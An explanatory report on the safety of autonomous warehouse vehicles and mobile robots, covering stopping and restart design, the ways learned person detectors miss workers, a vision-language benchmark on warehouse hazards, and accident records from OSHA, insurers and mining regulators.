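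NIST's experiments showed that braking helps even when a collision is unavoidable. In one run the AGV struck the cylinder about half a second after it entered the path and took another two seconds to stop. The researchers recommended requiring manufacturers to demonstrate, with moving test pieces and at various speeds, that the vehicle reduces its energy to a safe level. They left the standards committee to decide what level is safe.

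Several of these texts have newer editions, so a manufacturer has to check the older provisions against the current texts before relying on them. The current edition of ISO 3691-4, from June 2023, has more detailed requirements for the active detection field and the stop function, including the maximum distance between emergency stop devices, according to Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023). TÜV Rheinland's figures come from the 2020 edition, and the 2023 revision updated the clauses and the annex that contain them. ISO registered a draft of the next edition on 8 April 2026, and the German public enquiry on the draft closed on 9 September. The B56.5 exception quoted above comes from the edition in force in 2012, and the current edition dates from 2024.

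### When standing still is not safe

Harder braking shortens the stop but can tip the truck or throw off its load. Suppose a forklift is driving forks first and the combined centre of gravity of truck and load is 0.4 m behind the front axle. If a raised load puts that centre 2.0 m above the floor, the truck starts to tip forward at a deceleration of about 2.0 m/s² (gravity × 0.4 / 2.0). With the forks lowered and the centre at 0.8 m, the limit is 4.9 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² would halve the braking distance in the earlier example, but it could tip the truck if the forks were raised. A slippery load can slide off at a deceleration well below the tipping limit.

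Spring brakes usually clamp with the same force whatever the truck is carrying, while controlled braking can adapt to the load. A simpler approach is to limit the truck's speed whenever the forks are raised, so that moderate braking is enough.

Where the truck stops also affects safety. ISO 3691-4 defines an escape route as space for a person to get away from a hazard, and a stopped truck can block that space. If a fire alarm stops every truck on a site, some may end up in doorways. A truck can also stop with a person pinned between its load and a wall. The brake springs that hold the truck in place when the power is off then keep the person pinned until someone releases the brakes or drives the truck back.

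Automatic restart, which ISO defines as resuming without outside input once the conditions that stopped the truck have cleared, can also be dangerous. An empty protective field is weak evidence that the person has gone. Suppose a truck stops because a worker walks up to it, and the worker then climbs onto its deck to straighten a box. The worker's legs are now above the scanner's plane, so a truck that restarts once its field has been clear for two seconds, as the MiR600 does, would drive off with the worker on board.

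Standards for protective equipment distinguish between a trip function, which stops a machine when someone enters an area, and presence sensing, which keeps it stopped while they remain there. A scanner that is adequate for tripping may have blind spots that make it inadequate for presence sensing. Similarly, a learned detector that misses a kneeling worker in one image will probably miss the same worker in the next, because neither the worker nor the truck has moved. Waiting two seconds therefore adds little protection.

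The cautious alternative is a restart interlock, which keeps the truck stationary until a person confirms that the area is clear. Ding and colleagues used one in their test cell, where an operator had to clear the area after every stop and acknowledge the stop on a control panel.

### A robot that falls when the power is cut

Their cell contained a Unitree G1, a two-legged robot that carried small cubes between two stations in an area of 3 by 1.5 m. A wheeled truck on a level floor stays standing when its power is cut, but a walking robot topples, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop. Machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, whereas a balancing robot is harmless only while its software keeps it upright. The engineers call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

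They therefore replaced the contactors with a command. A light curtain (a row of beams across the open side of the cell) signals a certified safety controller, which sends the robot a wireless command to stand still. The robot cannot always stop immediately, because it has to finish its step if one foot is in the air, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

The engineers put the mechanical stop at 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and the whole worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds with the normal wireless delay, or nearly 1.3 seconds with the 192 ms limit. ISO 13855 sets the distance between a light curtain and the hazard at S = K × T + C. K is the walking speed of 1.6 m/s, T is the total response time, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain reacts. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, C is 0.13 m. The curtain would have to stand 1.9 m from the nearest point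 the robot can reach, or 2.2 m with the longer delay. Both distances exceed the cell's 1.5 m depth.

In tests, the engineers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill every time in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that the design can work, but twelve trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of about one in five, at 95% confidence. The engineers do not claim a performance level for the complete stop, because nobody has established how often the balancing software fails.

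They tentatively compare the halt to stop category 1. Category 2 seems the closer match, since the robot needs power to stay upright after it stops. The draft of the next ISO 3691-4 would not apply to such a robot in any case. Its scope, as published in BSI's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification. Part 4*, covers machines with at least three wheels "which remain stable in the absence of power".

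### Waiting for an operator

On a wheeled truck, the main cost of a cautious stop is lost work. Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, measured this on an autonomous forklift for construction sites. The machine weighs about 1.7 tonnes, lifts 1.5 tonnes and drives at up to 6 km/h. When driving forwards, it tracks clusters of lidar points and brakes if one lies in its path or is about to enter it. The developers chose not to let it plan a way round the obstacle. It stays where it is until a person confirms that it may continue. (They call this an emergency stop, although the vehicle triggers it automatically.)

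Over 303 minutes of operation, the forklift moved 84 pallets and needed 25 interventions. Collision avoidance caused roughly two-thirds of these, or about one stop every 18 minutes. Many of these stops occurred near the edge of the mapped area, where the researchers had set strict limits. Dust triggered others in sunny weather. Interventions of all kinds averaged 5.9 an hour in sunny weather, compared with 2.5 in rain. The system also stopped correctly for people in its path, but such stops were rare.

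Manual control took only 13 minutes in total, 10 of them because of a single satellite positioning fault. After a collision stop, a worker just had to check that the way was clear and press a button once.

The larger drawback is that someone has to be near enough to look. At the same rate, a fleet of 20 trucks would produce more than 60 collision stops an hour. If nearly all of them were false, workers would have good reason to press the button without checking, and that check is the only safeguard before the truck moves again. Letting the truck restart or steer round obstacles by itself would save labour, but it would then rely entirely on its sensors to determine whether the way is clear.

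Huemer and colleagues propose reducing the stops by setting the warning distance by obstacle type, with large margins for people and moving objects and smaller ones for fixed objects. If the software misclassified a worker as a post, the worker would get the smaller margin.

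## How learned detectors miss people and objects

A perception failure is any difference between the detector's report and the actual scene that changes whether, or when, the vehicle stops. The detector may miss a person entirely, report them too late or at the wrong distance, or locate them correctly but label them as a post. Reporting an obstacle that does not exist is also a failure, because it causes a false stop. Missing someone in a distant side aisle is not a failure unless that person walks into the vehicle's path and the detector still does not report them.

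### Faults, noise and functional insufficiencies

If a truck's detector misses a worker crouching beside a rack, the cause may be a component fault, such as a camera that keeps sending the same old image. It could also be random error. In dim light, pixel brightness fluctuates, so the detector might give the worker a score of 0.47 in one image and 0.53 in the next, on either side of a threshold of 0.5. Another possible cause is a functional insufficiency, such as a network that learned mostly from pictures of standing people and gives the crouching worker a score of about 0.2 in every image.

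| Cause of the miss | What happens if the scene recurs | Can fault diagnosis find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | The detector fails until someone repairs the part | Usually |
| Random error from noise | The detector sometimes succeeds | No, but the next image may correct it |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector fails nearly every time | No |

Fault diagnosis tests whether the hardware and software are working as built. A memory test finds damaged network weights, a watchdog timer detects late output, and two processors can run the same calculation and compare results. None of these checks helps with the crouching worker, because the weights are intact, the output is on time, and both processors compute the same value, 0.2.

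Functional insufficiencies are typical of learned detectors because developers specify the task through training data instead of an exact written specification. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write such a specification, for example to define what a human looks like. If the training data contain no crouching people, the specification has an undocumented gap even though the code has no errors.

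### The Fraunhofer study

Kurzidem and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Munich, built a person detector for a fixed robot arm in a laboratory that imitates a production hall. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles. The arm has to stop for people but keep working when an AGV passes. The study covers only stopping the arm, and the team assumed that the AGVs had their own conventional protection.

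The team looked for situations in which detectors perform poorly, including people who were partly hidden or completely covered. The test set had 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled persons, and the network missed 1,897 of them, or 25%. The share would probably be much lower on an ordinary shift, with most people upright and in full view. The figure also describes the network's raw output, before results from successive frames are combined. Combining nine frames in a row would meet the team's target if the misses were independent of one another, but misses caused by a functional insufficiency are not independent.

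The researchers attribute the dangerous situations they found to three causes but don't report how many misses each accounts for. One is occlusion, as when a worker carries a box that hides most of their body from the camera. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, an earlier benchmark from 2022, found the same weakness in seven other pedestrian detectors, whose performance fell as the hidden share of the body rose from 0 to 99%. The Fraunhofer team's remedy is to view the room from several sides, which a truck cannot do with its own cameras because they are all in nearly the same place.

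Occlusion can also cause errors in estimated distance. Many systems calculate distance as if the lowest visible part of a person touches the floor. If a camera is 1 m above the floor and a crate hides the lowest 30 cm of a worker 3 m away, the calculated distance is 4.3 m.

Detectors can also miss people in unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe, because people in most training sets stand or walk. The remaining cause of missed detections is unexpected appearance, such as a fire protection suit that changes a person's outline and texture. More varied training data would help with both, but only for the poses and clothes it includes.

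As a fallback, the team added a motion detector from classical computer vision, which uses no machine learning. It can register someone tying a shoe because the person moves, even if the network does not recognize the pose. However, it would miss a person lying unconscious and still, and it would also register a passing AGV. The method suits a fixed camera much better than a truck, because the whole scene shifts between images taken from a moving truck and the software would first have to subtract the truck's own motion.

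### High-visibility clothing

The reflective strips on safety clothing send light back towards its source, so a car driver, who sits close to the headlamps, sees them shine. A camera near a lamp also records bright strips, but it may show little of the wearer between them.

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports tests of three 2023 cars at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing the road at night. When the mannequin wore black clothes with reflective strips at the joints, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow in any trial at any of the three street lighting levels. The Subaru stopped in time in all but one trial. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces rather than one human form. They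 left open whether real workwear, which has fluorescent fabric between the strips, would have the same effect.

Later that year AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) supplied part of the answer. The American motoring association dressed its mannequin in a shirt and trousers of ANSI Class 3, the most conspicuous American grade of workwear. By day, the clothing did no harm to any of the four cars. At night, the results differed sharply:

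| Car | Avoided the mannequin at night, ordinary clothes | Avoided it at night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five runs with workwear, although it had reacted in three of the five with ordinary clothes. If clothing made no difference, there would be about a one-in-twelve chance of all three reactions falling in the ordinary-clothes runs. This is weak evidence on its own, but the Honda in Kidd and Spivey's tests also failed to react to a reflective jacket. The daytime results are the closer comparison for a camera in a well-lit warehouse, while a yard at night is more like the road tests.

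A lidar supplies its own light, so a reflective vest can dazzle it at any time of day. The sensor in *VisionSIM* (2026), a paper on simulating robot sensors, counts single photons. After a pixel registers one, it cannot detect another for about 11 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 1.65 m of range. A strong echo from a reflector therefore makes the pixel miss later photons, which biases the measured distance. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and housing and produces false points elsewhere in the image.

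*Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) describes experiments with the same lidar model and reflectors, including a safety vest, and warns that the glare can hide a person. The researchers also suppressed the glare while keeping the signal from a person wearing the vest, so better processing can solve part of the problem.

In one recording from *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a participant wore a reflective vest over black cotton, and the lidar returned only the points on the vest. A network that had learned the shape of whole people would receive only a torso and could miss the person. *LiDAR and Camera Detection Fusion* (2018) tested an industrial vehicle's sensors on people with and without vests, out of concern that the vests' bright echoes would cause false detections.

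### Lighting, dirt and shiny goods

A learned detector depends on the contrast between a person and the background, which changes with the lighting. Dim light also blurs moving people, because the camera keeps its shutter open longer. With a focal length of 600 pixels and an exposure of 20 ms, a person walking across the view 3 m away blurs over about six pixels. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that if all the good examples in the training data come from bright days and all the bad ones from dark nights, the network may learn to distinguish bright images from dark ones instead of good examples from bad.

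The effect of lighting can depend on clothing. When Kidd and Spivey dressed the mannequin in black, the Mazda reduced its speed by 30% with no street lighting, 31% at 10 lux and 84% at 20 lux. With white clothing, the reduction averaged 34% and barely changed with the lighting. A tester who varied only the lighting or only the clothing would have missed this. Warehouses are usually much brighter than 20 lux, but trucks also drive through dock doors, into unlit trailers and across yards.

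Dirt on a lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a hazy, low-contrast patch. The patch may obscure a worker enough that the detector's score for that person falls below the threshold. Certified safety scanners monitor their front window for dirt and switch off when it blocks too much light, but an ordinary camera doesn't unless a developer adds that check. Published measurements of how dirt affects learned detectors on industrial trucks are hard to find. Dust did trigger stops on Huemer and colleagues' forklift, but its collision avoidance used clusters of lidar points rather than a learned detector.

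Sensors also shift as they age and get knocked. If a camera 1 m above the floor tips down by one degree and nobody recalibrates it, the software estimates that a worker 5 m away is at 5.5 m.

Transparent goods give a camera little to recognize. The image of a glass pane consists mainly of whatever is behind it or reflected in it, as *GlassGuard* (2026) explains, so a network that estimates distance from appearance can misplace the pane and mark free space as blocked. Clear film is even harder to detect. *Saranga* (2026), which fitted palm-sized drones with ultrasound, used test walls of clear plastic less than 0.02 mm thick, about the thickness of stretch wrap, because lidars and other depth sensors often struggle with transparent materials.

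Polished metal causes missing measurements in depth images. In *FRA-NBV* (2026), a study of depth cameras, missing measurements appear as zeros, which can result from a shiny surface, random noise or a point out of range. A truck that treats zeros as free space may drive into a steel drum, but if it treats them as obstacles, it will stop in every open hall longer than the camera's range.

### Wide lenses and unfamiliar sites

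A fisheye lens lets a truck cover a wide area with few cameras, but it distorts the shape of people near the edge of the image. According to *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images* (2025), people's appearance varies more in fisheye images than in panoramic ones, and a partly hidden person may show too few features to be detected reliably.

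Distortion also affects position. Mori, Kano and colleagues (2025) tracked workers with 19 wide-angle ceiling cameras in a Japanese warehouse (*Multi-Camera Worker Tracking in Logistics Warehouse Considering Wide-Angle Distortion*). Converting an image position to a floor position is accurate only for points on the floor. If a camera hangs 6 m up and a worker stands 5 m to the side, converting the position of the middle of the body (0.9 m above the floor) places the worker 0.9 m too far away. The team estimated the position of the feet instead, and tracking accuracy improved by more than 20%. They had already corrected the lens distortion, but some remained after they mounted the cameras.

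A new site has different racks, pallets and viewpoints. The network may have learned the old background along with the people in front of it, and nobody can tell from the weights how much it relies on each. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) tested a more drastic change than most trucks would face. They took detectors that others had trained on road data and applied them to a lidar looking down from a factory crane. They retrained each detector with only 29 labelled point clouds from the site and tested it on 76 others, with ten people who did not appear in the training data.

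| Detector | People found within 5 m, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 52% | 85% |
| VoxelNeXt | 43% | 73% |
| PointPillars | None | 43% |
| PV-RCNN | None | 24% |

Seen from above, a person appears as a head and shoulders, a shape that rarely occurs in road data. A truck-mounted lidar in a new warehouse would still scan people from the side, so its performance should fall less. The table also shows how much a few dozen local examples can help. But the best detector still missed 15% of people within 5 m, even though the test required the reported box to overlap the true one only slightly.

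Objects pose the same difficulty. Sutar, Maheshwari and Mittal (2025), in *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments*, trained networks to find pallets and the openings for the forks. One network reached 95% accuracy on pallets but only 72% on the openings, which are small, often hidden and easily confused with shadows. A forklift that misjudges an opening can push the pallet off the far side of a rack. The training and test images came from the same pool of 1,694, of which 1,523 were from a public collection and 171 from a real warehouse. The scores therefore do not show how the network would perform in a warehouse that was not in its training images.

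### Correct detections that arrive late or disappear

A detector can find a person and still fail if the result comes too late. Jayawickrama and colleagues measured median processing times of 32 to 46 ms per point cloud for four detectors and 229 ms for PV-RCNN. If a lidar delivered ten clouds a second, PV-RCNN could process fewer than half of them. If the software queued the rest, after ten seconds it would be working on data more than five seconds old. Discarding old clouds avoids the queue, but a truck moving at 2.0 m/s still travels 0.46 m while PV-RCNN processes a cloud. The researchers used laboratory hardware that was running no other tasks, whereas a truck's computer may have to replan a route at the same time.

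Developers can shrink images to reduce processing time, but this can make the detector miss small or distant people. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, ran a widely used detector on street video from raised cameras. In a trial at its default image size of 640 pixels, it made at most five detections in four frames of each scene. At 1,280 pixels, with four times as many pixels to process, it found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in another. They did not retrain the detector for this viewpoint, so the rates themselves do not carry over to a truck.

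Tracking software, which links detections from one moment to the next, can remove a correct detection. It often withholds a new object until further data confirm it, in order to suppress one-off errors. Both trackers in the crane study required at least two successful matches before reporting a person. The test recordings contained three point clouds a second, so each extra cloud delayed the report by a third of a second, or 0.67 m of travel at 2.0 m/s. The delay is most harmful when a worker has just stepped out from behind a rack.

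Combining sensors, known as fusion, can have a similar effect. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a thesis on orchard vehicles, compares a network that received only lidar distances with one that also received the strength of each echo:

| Input | People found | People missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 642 | 77 | 101 |
| Distance and echo strength | 598 | 126 | 11 |

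The additional data removed nearly nine-tenths of the false detections but increased the misses by more than half. If a vehicle stopped only when both networks reported a person, it would find fewer than 83% of the people, because each network found some whom the other missed. If it stopped when either network reported a person, it would find at least 89%, but would also brake for nearly all the false detections from both.

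### False stops and wrong labels

The orchard networks mistook objects such as a tree trunk and a rubbish bin for people. Warehouses contain many upright objects of similar size, such as rack posts, rolled carpets and coats on hooks. Each can cause a false stop, and because the error comes from the object's appearance, the truck may stop at the same place on every trip.

Some false stops, however, come from the rule that turns a detection into a stop. Taiwo and Ekechi analysed one such rule, from their own earlier system, which uses only the sideways distance between a person and the robot. If x is the sideways distance, y the distance ahead and R the robot's radius, the true clearance is √(x² + y²) − R, while the rule uses |x| − R. The rule's value is never larger than the true clearance, so with exact positions it never misses a person who is too close. But the rule stops the robot for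 anyone in the strip ahead, however far away.

If people are spread evenly over a depth D and a robot of radius R should stop at a clearance of τ, about π(τ + R) / 2D of its stops are justified. For a radius of 0.3 m, a clearance of 0.5 m and a depth of 12 m, that is 10%. Taiwo and Ekechi applied the rule to hand-marked positions in three street scenes, with simulated robots, and found that between 7.5% and 20% of the stops were justified; no improvement to the detector would have prevented the rest.

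When positions came from the camera, the choice of rule also affected how many dangerous moments were missed. In one scene, the sideways rule kept a robot stopped needlessly 21% of the time and missed 13% of the dangerous moments. Using the estimated clearance cut needless stopping time to 1% but raised misses to 41%. Adding a margin for uncertainty in the position resulted in 12% needless stopping time and 15% misses.

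A wrong label is more dangerous when the vehicle or robot reacts differently to different objects. Kurzidem and colleagues require their detector not to confuse people with AGVs, because the robot arm keeps moving when an AGV approaches. They do not report how often it did so. Such errors could arise during non-maximum suppression. A detector often draws several boxes round one object, and this step deletes the lower-scoring box when two overlap heavily. If the software compares boxes with different labels, it can delete the box round a worker standing in front of a pallet and keep only the pallet's. A truck that stops for both would still stop, but one that slows only for people might not slow for the worker.

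### What vision-language models score on warehouse hazards

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text, and they encode far more knowledge about the world than a detector with a dozen labels. *LogiScope-VQA* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, September 2026) tested 20 of them on 10,274 questions about warehouse images and videos. Most of the material came from surveillance cameras at Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, and an image generator produced about a fifth. The questions cover, for example, where an object is, what a worker is doing and whether a scene is hazardous.

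| | All questions | Fine details of a single object |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics expert | 95% | 97% |
| Ten students without logistics training | 73% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 72% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 47% | 32% |

Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. GPT-5.5 scored 81% on judging whether staff were operating equipment correctly, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 80%. Most of the models also tended to report hazards that were not there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the scores may understate what the best models can now do.

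The benchmark is of little direct use for judging real-time detection. It measures the share of correct answers, but not response times or how often a model misses a person in a truck's path. Large models of this kind commonly take a second or more to answer, during which a truck moving at 2.0 m/s travels at least 2 m. These models are better suited to reviewing recorded footage or inspecting a site for blocked exits.

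Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' weak scores on fine details partly to wide-angle, low-resolution and crowded images. Trucks' cameras often produce such images too, so this result is still relevant to their detectors. Letting the models reason for longer did not help much. For Qwen3.5-Plus, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, it raised the score on risk questions from 72 to 80%, while the perception score went from 69 to 68%.

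## What accident records show

Accident records seldom contain enough detail to determine why a vehicle injured someone. The sensor may not have detected the person, the software may have registered them without stopping the vehicle, or the vehicle may have stopped too late. Someone may have muted the protective field, or the injured person may have been working on the vehicle. In the few records with enough detail to distinguish these causes, the most common problem is a vehicle that had stopped and then started again.

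### What the counts include

Since January 2015, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required employers it covers to report every work-related amputation, eye loss and hospital admission within 24 hours, according to its summary of the reports from 2015 to 2021. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of these accidents, about three a year, resulting in 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The paper concluded that collision avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs.

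The true number is higher because the reports omit injuries treated without a hospital stay, and deaths are recorded separately. The reports also cover only workplaces under federal jurisdiction, which excludes private employers in states with their own safety agencies, such as Washington.

Compensation claims include milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the records of Ohio's state insurer for words such as "robot", "AGV" and "driverless". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 results and kept 1,076 claims. Of these, 937 involved fixed robots, 64 (5.9%) involved mobile robots, and the reviewers could not classify the other 75. In 85% of the claims, the worker missed no more than a week of work.

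Only four of the 1,076 claims came from transportation, warehousing and utilities. This is poor evidence that warehouses were safe, because most very large employers insure themselves, so they do not appear in the data. Those employers probably include many of the biggest users of mobile robots.

Mobile robots caused 30% of the accidents in the federal reports but were involved in only 6% of the Ohio claims. This may be because mobile robots cause more serious injuries than fixed robots, or because the federal data cover a later period, when more mobile robots were in use, but the counts aren't enough to tell which.

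Keyword searches also return accidents involving vehicles that people were driving. *JOHN DEERE COMPANY*, a copy of an OSHA report on the website RecallCheck, describes how a worker in Illinois was struck in 2018 by cargo on a passing "automated guided vehicle" that a colleague was driving.

### Injuries described in a sentence

On 12 June 2021, an employee at the Silgan Dispensing plant in Grandview, Missouri, was working on a stalled AGV when a second AGV struck his right leg with its forks and broke his shinbone. RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview* reproduces the employer's report in a single sentence. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, adds the detail about the forks and gives the time as 9:30 a.m.

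The repair explains why the man was there, but not why the second AGV failed to stop. Its forks may have extended beyond the protective field, or the control system may have muted the field so that the AGV could pick up a pallet. The man may have moved into its path too late for it to stop. The AGV may have had weaker protection on the side with the forks. *Death by AGV is a Tragic Surprise*, in Material Handling & Logistics, quotes the 2012 edition of the American standard B56.5 as requiring a stop for obstructions sensed "in the main direction of travel". A forklift AGV often drives the other way when it collects a load. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the published record does not contain the facts needed to tell which is correct.

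OSHA's report classes the accident as a strike by rolling equipment "other than powered vehicle", although an AGV is a powered vehicle. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues note in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that robot injuries have no standard classification codes, which makes the injuries hard to find and count.

Other reports are equally short, but some narrow down the cause. RecallCheck's *UPS* describes an AGV in Texas that was moving a pole in September 2021 when the pole struck a worker in the chest. This is the most likely example of a gap in sensor coverage, because a protective field near the floor may not extend as far as a long load. RecallCheck's *Ricoh Logistics Corporation* describes a temporary worker in Georgia who got off a clamp truck (a lift truck that grips loads from the sides) in 2017 and was pinned between the truck and an AGV. He may have stepped into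 the AGV's path when it was already too close to stop.

Another OSHA narrative on RecallCheck describes a 2019 accident in Wisconsin. An employee was steering an AGV manually when it swung round and hit a second AGV, breaking the employee's leg between the two vehicles. Automatic detection on the first AGV may have played no part, since a person was in control.

Even a fatal accident can be reported without a known cause. In 2012, an employee who oversaw the AGVs at a Kraft warehouse in Granite City, Illinois, died after an AGV pinned him against a metal rack. Investigators had not established how it happened when Material Handling & Logistics reported the accident. The magazine's article *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012) quoted an OSHA spokesman as saying the agency had "not had this type of event before".

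Conventional sensors' detection failures have probably caused injuries. *AGVs and Forklifts Gaining Sight for Safety* (Bostelman, 2013) refers to published information about AGV accidents in which onboard sensors did not detect nearby workers.

### Vehicles that started again

The most informative warehouse case is a death at a water bottling plant in Washington state on 9 December 2015. The plant used driverless forklifts that stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and hung in the detection field. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* reproduces the state investigators' account, in which employees said these strips frequently set off the alarms.

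That day an alarm sounded, and a 45-year-old dock coordinator went to the forklift. Nobody saw what happened next. The investigators believe he bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensor's field, and pulled the plastic away. With the obstacle gone, the forklift resumed its task and lowered the forks, crushing him against its wheel cover. The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, but he apparently had not done so. The emergency stop would have kept the forklift still until someone reset it.

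The sensor detected the plastic and the forklift stopped, so the failure was in the restart. The forklift could restart when its detection field was empty, but that field did not cover the space under the forks. The stop was also a false stop, since a strip of plastic is harmless, and it gave the worker a reason to reach into the most dangerous place on the vehicle.

The investigators recommended training, spot checks and written procedures based on the manufacturer's requirements. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the plant bought long-handled snipping tools so that workers could remove plastic from a distance. These measures reduce the danger but depend on workers following the procedure each time. A restart interlock would have kept the forks up after the plastic was gone. A detector that could safely ignore loose plastic film might have prevented the stop.

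Mining regulators publish more detailed accounts of accidents involving driverless haul trucks. These trucks are far larger than warehouse vehicles and mostly operate away from people on foot, so their accident frequencies do not apply to warehouses, but the sequences of events are still comparable.

*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes two autonomous trucks that stopped after a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Other vehicles nearby had lost their connections, and the trucks stopped because the control system was keeping a safety zone around those vehicles. Operators believed that the trucks themselves had lost their connections and went to recover them manually. When staff deactivated the last disconnected vehicle, the safety zone disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns and then drove forward as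 the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

The trucks were stationary but not in a mode that made them safe to approach. The contributory causes listed by WorkSafe WA include the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board and the operators' failure to notice the lights that showed each truck's mode.

A similar restart led to a collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. According to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly, communications failed, and the operator of a manned excavator lowered its bucket and left the cab. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back, and an autonomous truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. The state's chief inspector of coal mines said no equipment was defective, so a search for broken components would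 not have revealed the hazard.

### Late detection and missing sensors

At another Western Australian mine, an autonomous haul truck detected a manned water cart but could not stop in time. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how the truck turned across the cart's path at night. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground, and the cart's driver did not know where the truck would go. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h, or 11 metres per second, when it detected the cart. The driver had minor injuries.

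Marking the junction or slowing the truck before the turn would have helped even with the same sensors, while a more sensitive detector would have done so only if it had picked up the cart earlier.

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes how a dozer with no obstacle sensing reversed into a manned 120-tonne excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales on 27 May 2019. The dozer navigated by satellite positioning, and its control system had no information about the excavator's location. The excavator lacked the equipment to report its position to the dozers. A second system could have shown the excavator on the remote operator's screen, but it wasn't working because a sensor was damaged.

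The four cameras on each dozer were for the remote operator, who was dealing with a fault on another dozer. A ridge of earth that should have separated the machines was missing, and the excavator's driver thought all the dozers were working elsewhere. The dozer, still driving towards its programmed position, pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and kept driving into it. It stopped about 14 seconds after first contact, once its control system had registered slipping tracks for five seconds. The excavator's driver was unhurt but needed help to get out.

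The mine's risk assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard, but the mine had decided it was not reasonably practicable. After the accident, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that stops any dozer coming within 20 metres. The system relies on both machines reporting their positions and doesn't detect people on foot. The mine therefore requires everyone entering the area to carry a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres, but the person has to notice the danger and activate the device.

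In a case prosecuted in Britain, Saica Pack failed to assess the risk from automated transfer vehicles at its Hartlepool factory until 2017, although it had bought the factory in 2008, according to HSM's *Fine after worker has leg trapped* (2019). A month after the assessment, one of the vehicles trapped an employee's leg against a conveyor.

A vehicle's brakes or tyres can also fail to stop it when the control system orders a stop. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that two autonomous trucks collided at the Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia in March 2019 after losing traction on a wet road. The trucks were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h, and nobody was injured.

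### An injury without a missed person

In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured an aerosol can of bear repellent. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a later opinion article in EHS Today, reports that more than 50 workers received treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. It says the robot operated as designed, but the safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying.

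On that account, this was a failure to assess the hazards of the goods, and no detector missed a person in the robot's path. A perfect person detector would have made no difference because the chemical reached people the robot never touched. The article does not explain how the robot punctured the can. If the robot drove over it on the floor, a failure of obstacle detection would have been part of the cause.

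A count of "robot injuries" could include all 24 hospital admissions, almost as many as the 27 mobile-robot injuries that Sanders and colleagues found over eight years. Such a count would misrepresent how often vehicles hit people.

### Why the records do not yield a failure rate

Calculating how often vehicles injure people requires both the number of injuries and the number of hours the vehicles operated near people. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate injuries per worker, because they did not have reliable employee counts for every employer. The operating hours of the vehicles in the federal reports are also unknown.

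The estimated accident rate depends heavily on the assumed number of robots and their operating hours. If 5,000 mobile robots had each run for 4,000 hours a year, the 23 accidents over eight years would give a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With 50,000 robots, the rate would be ten times lower. Neither rate could be compared directly with a safety function's dangerous failure rate, which counts component faults rather than injuries.

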